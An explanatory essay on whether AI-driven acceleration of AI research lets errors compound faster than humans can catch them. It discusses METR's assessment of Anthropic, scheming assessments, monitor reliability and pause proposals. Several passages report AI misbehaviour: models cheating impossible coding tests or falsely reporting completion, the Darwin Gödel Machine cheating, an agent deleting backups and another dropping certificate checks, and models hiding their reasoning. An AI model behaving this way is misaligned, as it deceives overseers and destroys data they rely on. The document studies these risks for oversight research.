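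Security work has a similar bottleneck. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the limit on cyber defence has already moved from finding flaws to repairing them quickly. Some banks blamed November's outages on rushed repairs. If they are right, some organisations responded by repairing flaws faster than they could test the repairs.

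Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research a great deal even if people keep all the decisions about direction, because these make up less than a tenth of the work. If they make up 5%, Amdahl's law allows up to a twentyfold speedup. But that estimate leaves out the work of checking what AI has done, which grows with its output. Some employees already find it hard to keep up. One described days when everything breaks for reasons they don't understand, and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." More time for review would help with the volume, but Conitzer also worried that people might not understand what they approve.

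### Agents that do research

AI does best at research when someone else has set the goal and a program can measure progress. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs won't speed up 52-fold. The correctness checks let Claude try many changes without a person inspecting each one.

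In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious test, in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The problem resembles the position people will be in if they have to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. The score had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap it recovered:

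$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of work in total. If the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents worked far more hours than two people can in a week, but they cost only about $22 an hour and designed every experiment themselves.

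The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and decided how to score it. Scoring required correct answers, which a weak supervisor in a real case might not have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can search for methods quickly, but weaker evidence that they can solve the supervision problem. In Chen and colleagues' later work on alignment failures, the agents' methods did carry over to larger models, but those were still fairly small.

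Anthropic has also tested whether models can choose what to do next. It deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and the person's choice left room for improvement, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

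These two results suggest using Claude for a second opinion rather than letting it make every decision. If its suggestions are better 64% of the time when a person is about to go wrong and 20% of the time otherwise, they would be better more than half the time only if people chose badly in more than about two-thirds of cases. But nobody knows in advance which decisions will be detours.

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. The company says that, for now, people are also better at deciding which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. People have to make more of these decisions as agents produce results faster.

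Reviewers can decide whether to trust a result by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

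Agents can speed up research as a whole even if people still have to choose the questions and check the answers. The best outside evidence on how much comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

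METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

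The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

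METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

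A doubling in the pace of AI progress would make institutions slower relative to AI even if their response times stayed the same. A regulator that needs a year to respond would do so after what used to be two years of progress. However, METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where automatic checks work best. Work that depends on human judgement may have sped up less, and it may contain the errors people most need to catch.

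Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle the question.

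METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In June, Anthropic had described human code review as a bottleneck. It may have found better ways to check code since then, or its staff may be checking each change less carefully. Either could keep the pace up, but less careful checking would probably miss more errors.

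### The threshold and the securities filing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold meant to give early warning of such a speed-up. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic both observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research and considers AI automation of research a plausible cause.

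Agreeing on whether the company has crossed this line has proved hard. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. In a private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

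In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, judged that the company had crossed it.

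The disagreement is partly about measurement. When reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03. Setting a sharp threshold on such an uncertain quantity allows long delays at the second stage of correction, which is agreeing that there is a problem. Here the speed itself was not an error, but almost four months passed between the models in question and METR's published view that the warning might already have been due.

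Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe the risks to investors. Its amended registration statement, *S-1/A-1*, filed on 2 November 2026, added that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the new wording, which is based on internal estimates and expectations for future models.

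In the first version of the filing, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that its models could develop so quickly that it would be unable to put adequate safety measures in place, and that more autonomous systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention" (as quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies have legal reasons to list risks generously in these documents, and Anthropic's list filled 93 of 335 pages, so the warning is not a prediction that safeguards will fall behind. However, Anthropic isn't assuring investors that they will keep up.

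### What outsiders can learn from these reports

Anthropic has reasons to report both high and low figures. A company selling shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly, and one that wants the world to have the option of a pause has reason to stress the danger. But crossing its own threshold of a twofold speed-up could bring extra safety duties, which gives it a reason to report a figure just below that. An outsider can't tell from these motives whether any particular figure is too high or too low.

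Outside review can expose weak arguments, even when the company supplies the data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and decided the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting reliable answers. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. By August, METR's staff were working inside the company with much better access. This improves the checking, but it depends on Anthropic's permission, and readers still have to trust METR about most of the evidence that the company removed.

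The published figures mostly measure how fast AI companies work, but the argument from speed also requires figures on how fast they correct mistakes. Anthropic could help by publishing how many serious bugs its engineers find after merging code and how long each had been there. For alignment, it would need to report how many known flaws in one model reappear in the next. Neither figure would cover undiscovered errors, but a steady rise in the time taken to find bugs would be a warning that review was falling behind. There is good evidence that development has sped up at Anthropic and that human review is under strain, but no public evidence yet on whether more errors are getting through as a result.

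## The argument that fast self-improvement lets errors build up

Even if AI companies published every bug they found, the figures would leave out the errors that nobody recognises as errors. These are the subject of the fourth premise of the argument from speed, which is that the most important mistakes still take human judgement to catch. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in detail that AI systems won't remove this need any time soon. They also doubt that human judgement is good enough for this, which makes their version of the argument more worrying than the premise alone.

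### Research that people can't reliably judge

The argument is directed at a leading plan for aligning very powerful AI, in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Each agent helps people study the next one, and together they write a safety assessment that estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, the developer releases the new agent, which then joins the team that assesses its successor.

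Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the team could produce a convincing but wrong assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They set aside the cases where an agent sabotages this work, or where the team fails to find a way to align the next agent and knows it.

The reason is that much of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear standard for a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if "human judgement is systematically flawed", which means people tend to approve the same wrong answers.

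Measuring alignment is one such task, because a developer can't put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from the results about the powerful system. Combining many uncertain results into one estimate is also hard to supervise. Even a routine safety test involves judgement, because someone has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

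People made mistakes of this kind long before AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. So putting people in charge of the fuzzy tasks would not guarantee that anyone caught the errors.

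### Why AI researchers' errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect people to miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans. Two already have some support. First, AI agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and human review is under strain at Anthropic. Second, agents that share training data and methods tend to make the same mistakes, a pattern seen in comparisons of several hundred models.

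A third reason is that AI systems make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This is easy to fix once someone notices it. A fourth reason is that much more capable systems might make arguments using concepts that people can't follow at all.

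The remaining reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 of the 100. Now suppose training removes the kinds of error they caught, leaving 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. At the same rates, reviewers will catch only about 9 of these 26, or 35%.

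In this example, the training did some good, because the number of errors that reviewers miss fell from 26 to 17. The danger is that reviewers, who now find 9 errors instead of 74, will conclude that the work is nearly free of errors. If training also teaches the agent to make wrong answers look right, the outcome is worse, because the number of subtle errors could rise.

Nobody has measured the combined size of these five effects against a human baseline. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models produce false work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. But they say many such errors are currently easy to catch, so these figures aren't evidence that reviewers miss them.

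### The lack of safe trial and error

Science usually recovers from bad judgement because researchers build on a false idea, get results that don't fit, and revise it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment it may not work at all, because the real test of an overoptimistic safety assessment is to release the AI. If the AI turns out to be misaligned and powerful, it could do catastrophic damage before anyone can learn from the mistake.

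This is a serious problem for only some errors. OpenAI released several models that mentioned goblins too often, found the cause and changed its training. Conitzer points to some safety failures in leading models over the past two years that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. People learned from these failures because they could see them and the damage was limited.

Developers can also test methods on models that are weaker than people, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch. Developers can therefore use trial and error in alignment at present. That would stop working if AI became able to do irreversible harm, or if results from weaker models stopped being a good guide to stronger ones. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for either to happen. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the easier ways to catch misbehaviour,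 but it is already becoming less reliable because newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail.

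Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before reading ten papers, people put the chance that the agent is scheming at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a different test, which a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. When the agent passes them all, the odds that it is scheming therefore fall to about 1 to 4,100.

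Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming agent passes every test. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is then

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1024} + 0.1 \approx 0.101$$

This is about a hundred times higher than before, and it raises the final estimate by about the same factor.

| Evidence | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
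| No papers | 20% |
| Ten papers, treated as independent | 0.02% |
| Ten papers that share the theory | 2.5% |
| A hundred papers that share the theory | 2.4% |
| Ten papers that share it and one that doesn't | 1.2% |

Adding ninety more papers of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while adding one paper that doesn't depend on the theory halves it. An AI research team could produce the ninety papers very quickly, and an assessment based on a hundred papers would look much more solid than one based on eleven.

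Real assessments are harder to correct than this one because people may not know which assumptions the papers share. One remedy is to base the assessment on a few key papers, so that people have fewer connections to understand. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice.

### Errors that compound across successors

The third premise is that AI systems pass errors on to their successors, so the problem grows when developers repeat the process. Anthropic warns that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, the ways people secure, monitor and shape them become much more important. Even rare misalignment could matter, because a model that misbehaves in one decision out of 10,000 would do so about a hundred times while making a million decisions about its successor's design.

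Successive generations of agents can also pass the same flawed tests. Suppose a developer uses the ten tests above on ten successive agents, each with a 20% chance of scheming, and every agent passes. Treating the results as independent would put the chance that at least one agent is scheming at about 0.2%, but the correct figure is about 45%. If the tests worked, all ten agents would pass only about 11% of the time, because at least one would probably be scheming and fail. If the tests can't detect scheming, all ten always pass. A perfect record is therefore a reason to suspect the tests, although a developer might easily take it as proof that its methods work.

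Whether rare errors accumulate depends on how often somebody removes them. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that every later model inherits. The chance that the current model is flawed reaches 11% after 12 generations and 39% after 50. But if each generation also has a 50% chance of removing an inherited flaw, the chance that the current model is flawed levels off at about 2%.

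Conitzer's objection is about who would remove the flaws. He thinks some help from AI with alignment research is a good idea, but he calls full automation a contradiction in terms. If people hand over all the research, creating the AI that does it is "the last bit of alignment work we do", and everything afterward depends on whether that first system is aligned. He allows one possible exception, in which the AI simulates people faithfully enough to count as consulting them. A less faithful simulation would depend on the AI's model of people, which might contain the mistakes that people needed to correct.

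People could also lose their influence without handing it over. Conitzer imagines an AI that wants to know what people think of its decisions but can't explain them in terms people understand. A dog can show that it prefers dinner to the park, but its owner can't usefully ask it whether to move to Japan or Turkey. An AI in the owner's position might be well aligned and still get no useful correction.

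Conitzer's point applies only to full automation. If people keep setting some of the goals and checking some of the results, they can still correct the first system later. But Bowkis and colleagues expect people to delegate more of the work as agents improve, so a developer might reach full automation gradually without deciding to.

### A judge that the AI can't change

Pesce accepts that errors build up in some kinds of self-improvement, but he attributes this to tests with gaps that an AI system can exploit. The system will eventually find those gaps, and each later round will then build on work that only appears to be correct. He therefore wants the test to be fixed and outside the self-improvement process, like a proof checker, so that the system can become more capable without gaining any power to change what counts as success.

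He adds a rule he calls a one-way ratchet. The process may make a test stricter automatically, but only a person can approve making it more lenient. His best example of the approach is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Its wins were genuine because it had no way to change the rules.

Fixed judges can also correct errors that people share. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a finite set of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart, and proposed an upper limit. According to Pesce, nearly everyone believed him for eighty years. In 2026 an AI system produced arrangements of points that exceeded the limit, and a proof checker confirmed the result.

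If this reply is right, the fourth premise is false for any goal that people can write as a fixed test. The goals vary widely in how fully they can be written that way.

| Goal | Fixed test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | The rules of the game | Nothing |
| Prove a theorem | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Make a program faster | A clock and a set of correct outputs | Faults on inputs outside the set |
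| Give good medical advice | Patients' health years later | Harm that nobody recorded |
| Have no hidden goals | None known | – |

The medical test is fixed and outside the AI's control, but its results come too late to guide a system that changes every few months. Hidden goals are harder to test for, because a scheming system might behave well whenever it detected a test. Pesce accepts that people would still have to judge whether a goal is right.

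The ratchet has a similar limit. "Stricter" has a clear meaning for a speed test, but an assistant has to be both cautious and helpful. If the process automatically tightened a test for caution, the assistant might refuse reasonable requests, and a person would have to notice the problem.

One way to judge how far Pesce is right would be to count how many serious failures of recent models broke a rule that developers could have written down in advance. The self-modifying agent that stopped checking security certificates supports him, since a fixed test for that would have been easy to write. OpenAI's goblins count against him, because nobody would have thought to test for goblins before they appeared. If most serious failures are like the certificate case, fixed tests could handle much of what the fourth premise assigns to human judgement.

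### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

The slowness of human institutions may also protect people from AI's errors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on human and organisational change than on what AI can do. This weakens the second premise, because an error in a new AI system can't spread through hospitals or courts that haven't adopted it. The history of electric motors is good evidence for this view. Factories took decades to benefit much from them because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers.

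However, slow adoption protects an organisation much less once it has adopted a system. A hospital might take five years to approve an AI assistant and then receive a new version overnight. CrowdStrike's customers had chosen its software at their own pace, but the faulty update reached millions of their machines within 78 minutes. Slow adoption would protect organisations better if they also tested each new version before using it.

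Slow adoption gives even less protection inside an AI laboratory, where the developer can use a new model before anyone else has it. In little more than a year, Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to having Claude write most of it. An error could pass through several generations of models there before any hospital or court adopted one.

Narayanan discusses the laboratory in a separate note about Anthropic's figures on automation. He argues that delegating a task to AI is a long way from automating it, and further still from automating the whole process around it. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear how much their users have gained. He expects AI to take over any task people understand well enough to specify. People would do the work that connects these tasks, which is essential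 but hard to formalise.

This would leave a human bottleneck in AI research too, which Narayanan thinks is good because it gives people enough chances to keep control. But he makes an exception for what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where the balance between people and AI "can break". He therefore agrees with the argument from speed about the case it mainly concerns, but disagrees about how close that case is.

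Anthropic's figures could help decide this. Its figure for the highest level of automation, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still 0% when he wrote. If that number rises and people remain just as busy between the tasks, his prediction will look right. But if developing new models involves fewer and fewer human decisions, slow institutions elsewhere will be little help.

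### A loop that stalls

The argument would also be much less urgent if self-improvement stalled. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone next to a loudspeaker, which turns sound into a howl. He expects agents with the same training to converge on the same ideas unless something outside the loop supplies variety. He argues that recent gains come largely from training on problems that a program can grade, such as coding and mathematics, and don't show that models can do the rest of what self-improvement requires.

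His main evidence is a 2026 test in which AI agents had to design and run their own studies to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering well, but they failed to respond to feedback or abandon approaches that clearly weren't working. Similarly, Anthropic's agents reported that there was nothing left to find in the AES cipher, until a researcher told them to keep going.

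Narayanan found similar weaknesses in his own group's research, but he gives them little weight because developers might overcome them soon. He is more concerned that everyone will use the same few models and end up with the same ideas, which could slow science even while individual researchers get more done.

If Salvaggio is right about convergence, his reply partly supports the argument it is meant to answer, because errors build up when agents keep repeating one mistaken idea. This would be less dangerous if the loop also stopped producing more capable systems, but agents might keep getting better at coding while repeating the same mistake about what people want.

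Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts a number on the weakness of the loop. On current data, he estimates that it would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement $g$ times as large, which leads to another, and so on. If $g$ is less than 1, the total is

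$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

The loop sustains itself only if $g$ reaches 1. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, $g$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and one unit of outside improvement leads to only 1.11 to 1.25 units in total. AI would then progress mainly because people kept supplying more computers, money and ideas.

Naam also argued in September 2026 that ideas get harder to find and that there was no sign yet of acceleration. METR's finding that November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before counts against the second argument, though a doubling is still far from an explosion. Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

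*Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that AI does improve AI but that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff. Neither view defeats the argument from speed, which doesn't require a sudden takeoff. Naam still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. If developers release a new generation every few months using ever more chips, errors can pass from one generation to the next however weak the self-improvement loop is.

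The time between generations is better to watch than the size of each improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can become infinite by a definite date only if the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. For example, if the first generation takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a year. If every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve would fit.

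A minimum generation time also limits how many successors an error can reach before people repair it. If the minimum is one month, an error that takes three months to repair can reach about three successors, but with no minimum it could reach any number. If generations keep getting shorter by a steady fraction, the stall reply will look wrong, but if they level off at a few months, developers will have a fairly predictable amount of time to find each error.

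### AI that corrects AI

The most hopeful reply is that AI could correct errors faster than people do. This would weaken the second premise, because correction would speed up along with the spread of errors. It would also weaken the fourth if AI could make the judgements that people now make. AI agents have already reduced ten known alignment problems in small models within days, although people had found the problems and built the tests. Conitzer agrees that some automated alignment research would be better than none if developers go ahead anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

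If this works, shorter generations could be an advantage. Suppose each model removes 30% of the errors it inherits and adds new ones equal to 10% of the old total. Errors then fall by a fifth each generation, and ten generations in a year would cut them by almost 90%. But if each model removes 10% and adds 30%, ten generations would multiply the errors about sixfold.

The good case requires AI that can judge fuzzy research well, and people can't train it just by rewarding the answers they like, because their own judgement is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Developers could train an agent on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also becomes good at designing new tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. Developers could also divide a hard question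 into parts that people can assess, but some parts would still require judgement, and someone would have to combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent.

Anthropic reports that its staff have had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less over the past year. This could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, but it could also mean that its mistakes have become harder to notice, or that busy staff no longer look as carefully.

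An experiment could separate these explanations. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Because the organisers would know where the errors were, they could measure the share that reviewers missed. They could also compare reviewers with and without AI help, and repeat the test with each new model. If AI-assisted reviewers kept finding most of the hidden errors as the models hiding them improved, that would be strong evidence against the fourth premise. However, deliberately hidden errors may differ from accidental ones, and organisers can only plant the kinds that somebody has thought of.

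### Noticing errors and undoing them

All these replies depend on whether someone or something can recognise an error, and slower development doesn't guarantee that. Suppose one developer releases a model every month and has tests with a 50% chance of exposing a certain flaw in each generation. The flaw would last about two months on average. If another developer releases one model a year but has no test that can detect the flaw, it would still be there after ten years and ten models.

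An error that nobody notices never gets corrected, so its correction delay is infinite and, under the delay condition from control theory, any growth is too fast. Slower development helps only if people use the extra time to look for errors in ways that could find them.

To correct an error, people must be able to undo it as well as notice it. To replace a flawed model, a developer needs an earlier version without the flaw and must know which later models learned from the flawed one. Researchers could trace the Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating because they had kept every version. PocketOS had backups too, but its agent deleted them. Restoring an old model also doesn't take back secrets that the flawed one published or return money that people lost by following its advice.

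Speed matters most at this point because more models and customers come to depend on a flawed system while people are still deciding what to do. The models a developer would normally use to trace the damage may also have inherited the flaw.

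## Proposals to slow AI development or speed up oversight

To catch AI errors in time, people can slow the process that spreads them or respond faster. Either change can satisfy the delay condition, which depends only on the growth rate multiplied by the delay. If errors doubled every 3.6 months, people would have to respond within about 5.2 months. If they needed 18 months, development would have to slow until errors doubled only every 12.5 months. In practice, slowing development requires competitors to cooperate, while speeding up oversight may require institutions to cut short their own debates.

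### A pause that others can verify

Anthropic argues that the world would benefit from being able to slow down work on the most capable AI models, or stop it for a while. It expects that it would join a pause if other developers with models at or near that level verifiably paused too. A pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

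Verification is the hardest condition for a pause to meet. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The silo has one purpose and stays where it is, while the run uses general-purpose chips in a data centre that may also do ordinary work. Developers would also be strongly tempted to cheat, because one that secretly carried on could take the lead. Governments have verified difficult agreements before, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic points out that the necessary equipment and trust took decades to build. A pause would therefore depend on governments building a new institution unusually quickly.

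Any company could pause on its own, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company leads. One sceptic told Scientific American that neither Elon Musk nor China would ever slow down. The magazine also noted that Anthropic's proposal came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. Anthropic's motives don't affect whether its conditions are the right ones, but a promise to stop if every serious rival stops requires very little of a company until the rivals agree.

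The main objection to a pause is that careful developers are more likely to respect it, which gives the least careful an advantage. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This is a good answer about rivals that depend on the leader's work, but it is weaker for those with strong research of their own.

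Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

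Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI development to slow down but not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to build very powerful AI safely. If it takes a year or two, the American lead might be long enough.

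### Conitzer's game

How strictly a pause would have to be enforced depends on what a developer could gain by breaking it. Conitzer studies this with a game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, and each process does expected damage $r$ to both players.

The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed. If the risks add up, two processes do twice as much damage as one. If the risks overlap completely, a second process adds no danger, because self-improvement is either disastrous or safe no matter who does it.

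| Case | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ | $-r$ | 0 |
| Risks add up, $r = 1/4$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Risks add up, $r = 3/4$ | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Risks add up, $r = 3/2$ | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Risks overlap | $1-r$ | $1-r$ | $-r$ | 0 |
| Risks overlap, $r = 3/2$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

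People often describe the race to build AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. With $r = 3/4$ and risks that add up, the race fits this description. Starting improves a player's payoff from −0.75 to −0.5 if the other starts, and from 0 to 0.25 if the other doesn't. So both start, and both get −0.5 instead of 0.

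This holds only for a limited range of risks. When risks add up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if $r$ is between 1/2 and 1. In that range, starting benefits the player who does it, but both players are worse off if both start. Below 1/2, both gain by going ahead. Above 1, starting hurts even the player who starts, so neither would start and they wouldn't need an agreement.

When risks overlap completely and $r$ is 3/2, a player whose rival holds back should hold back too, since 0 is better than −0.5. But if the rival has already started, the danger exists anyway, and joining in improves the payoff from −1.5 to −0.5. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but a tenant whose neighbour lights candles every night may as well light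 some too. He suggests that developers could end up going ahead out of habit, because they are used to doing so with less dangerous systems.

Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably between the two extremes. For example, if a second process raises the total damage by half, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when $r$ is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when $r$ is between 1 and 2.

Reliable inspection might be enough in a Stag Hunt, because a developer that can see its rival has stopped has no reason to start. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement also needs penalties, because a developer would gain by starting even if its rival had stopped. The players must also have similar estimates of the risk. A developer that puts $r$ at 1/4 will go ahead even if everyone else puts it at 3/2, and better evidence of danger might change its mind more easily than a treaty would. The game also leaves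 out any loss from coming second. If each side fears a rival's success for its own sake, as in a military race, a wider range of risks produces a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Waiting periods

Recursive self-improvement has no single moment when someone decides to start it, but Conitzer notes that people could create one by defining a red line. Under the red line Amodei proposes, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days after training it, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

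The gap between the two waiting periods fits a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player may accept a strict rule that binds everyone but only a mild one that binds it alone. The Straits Times links the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

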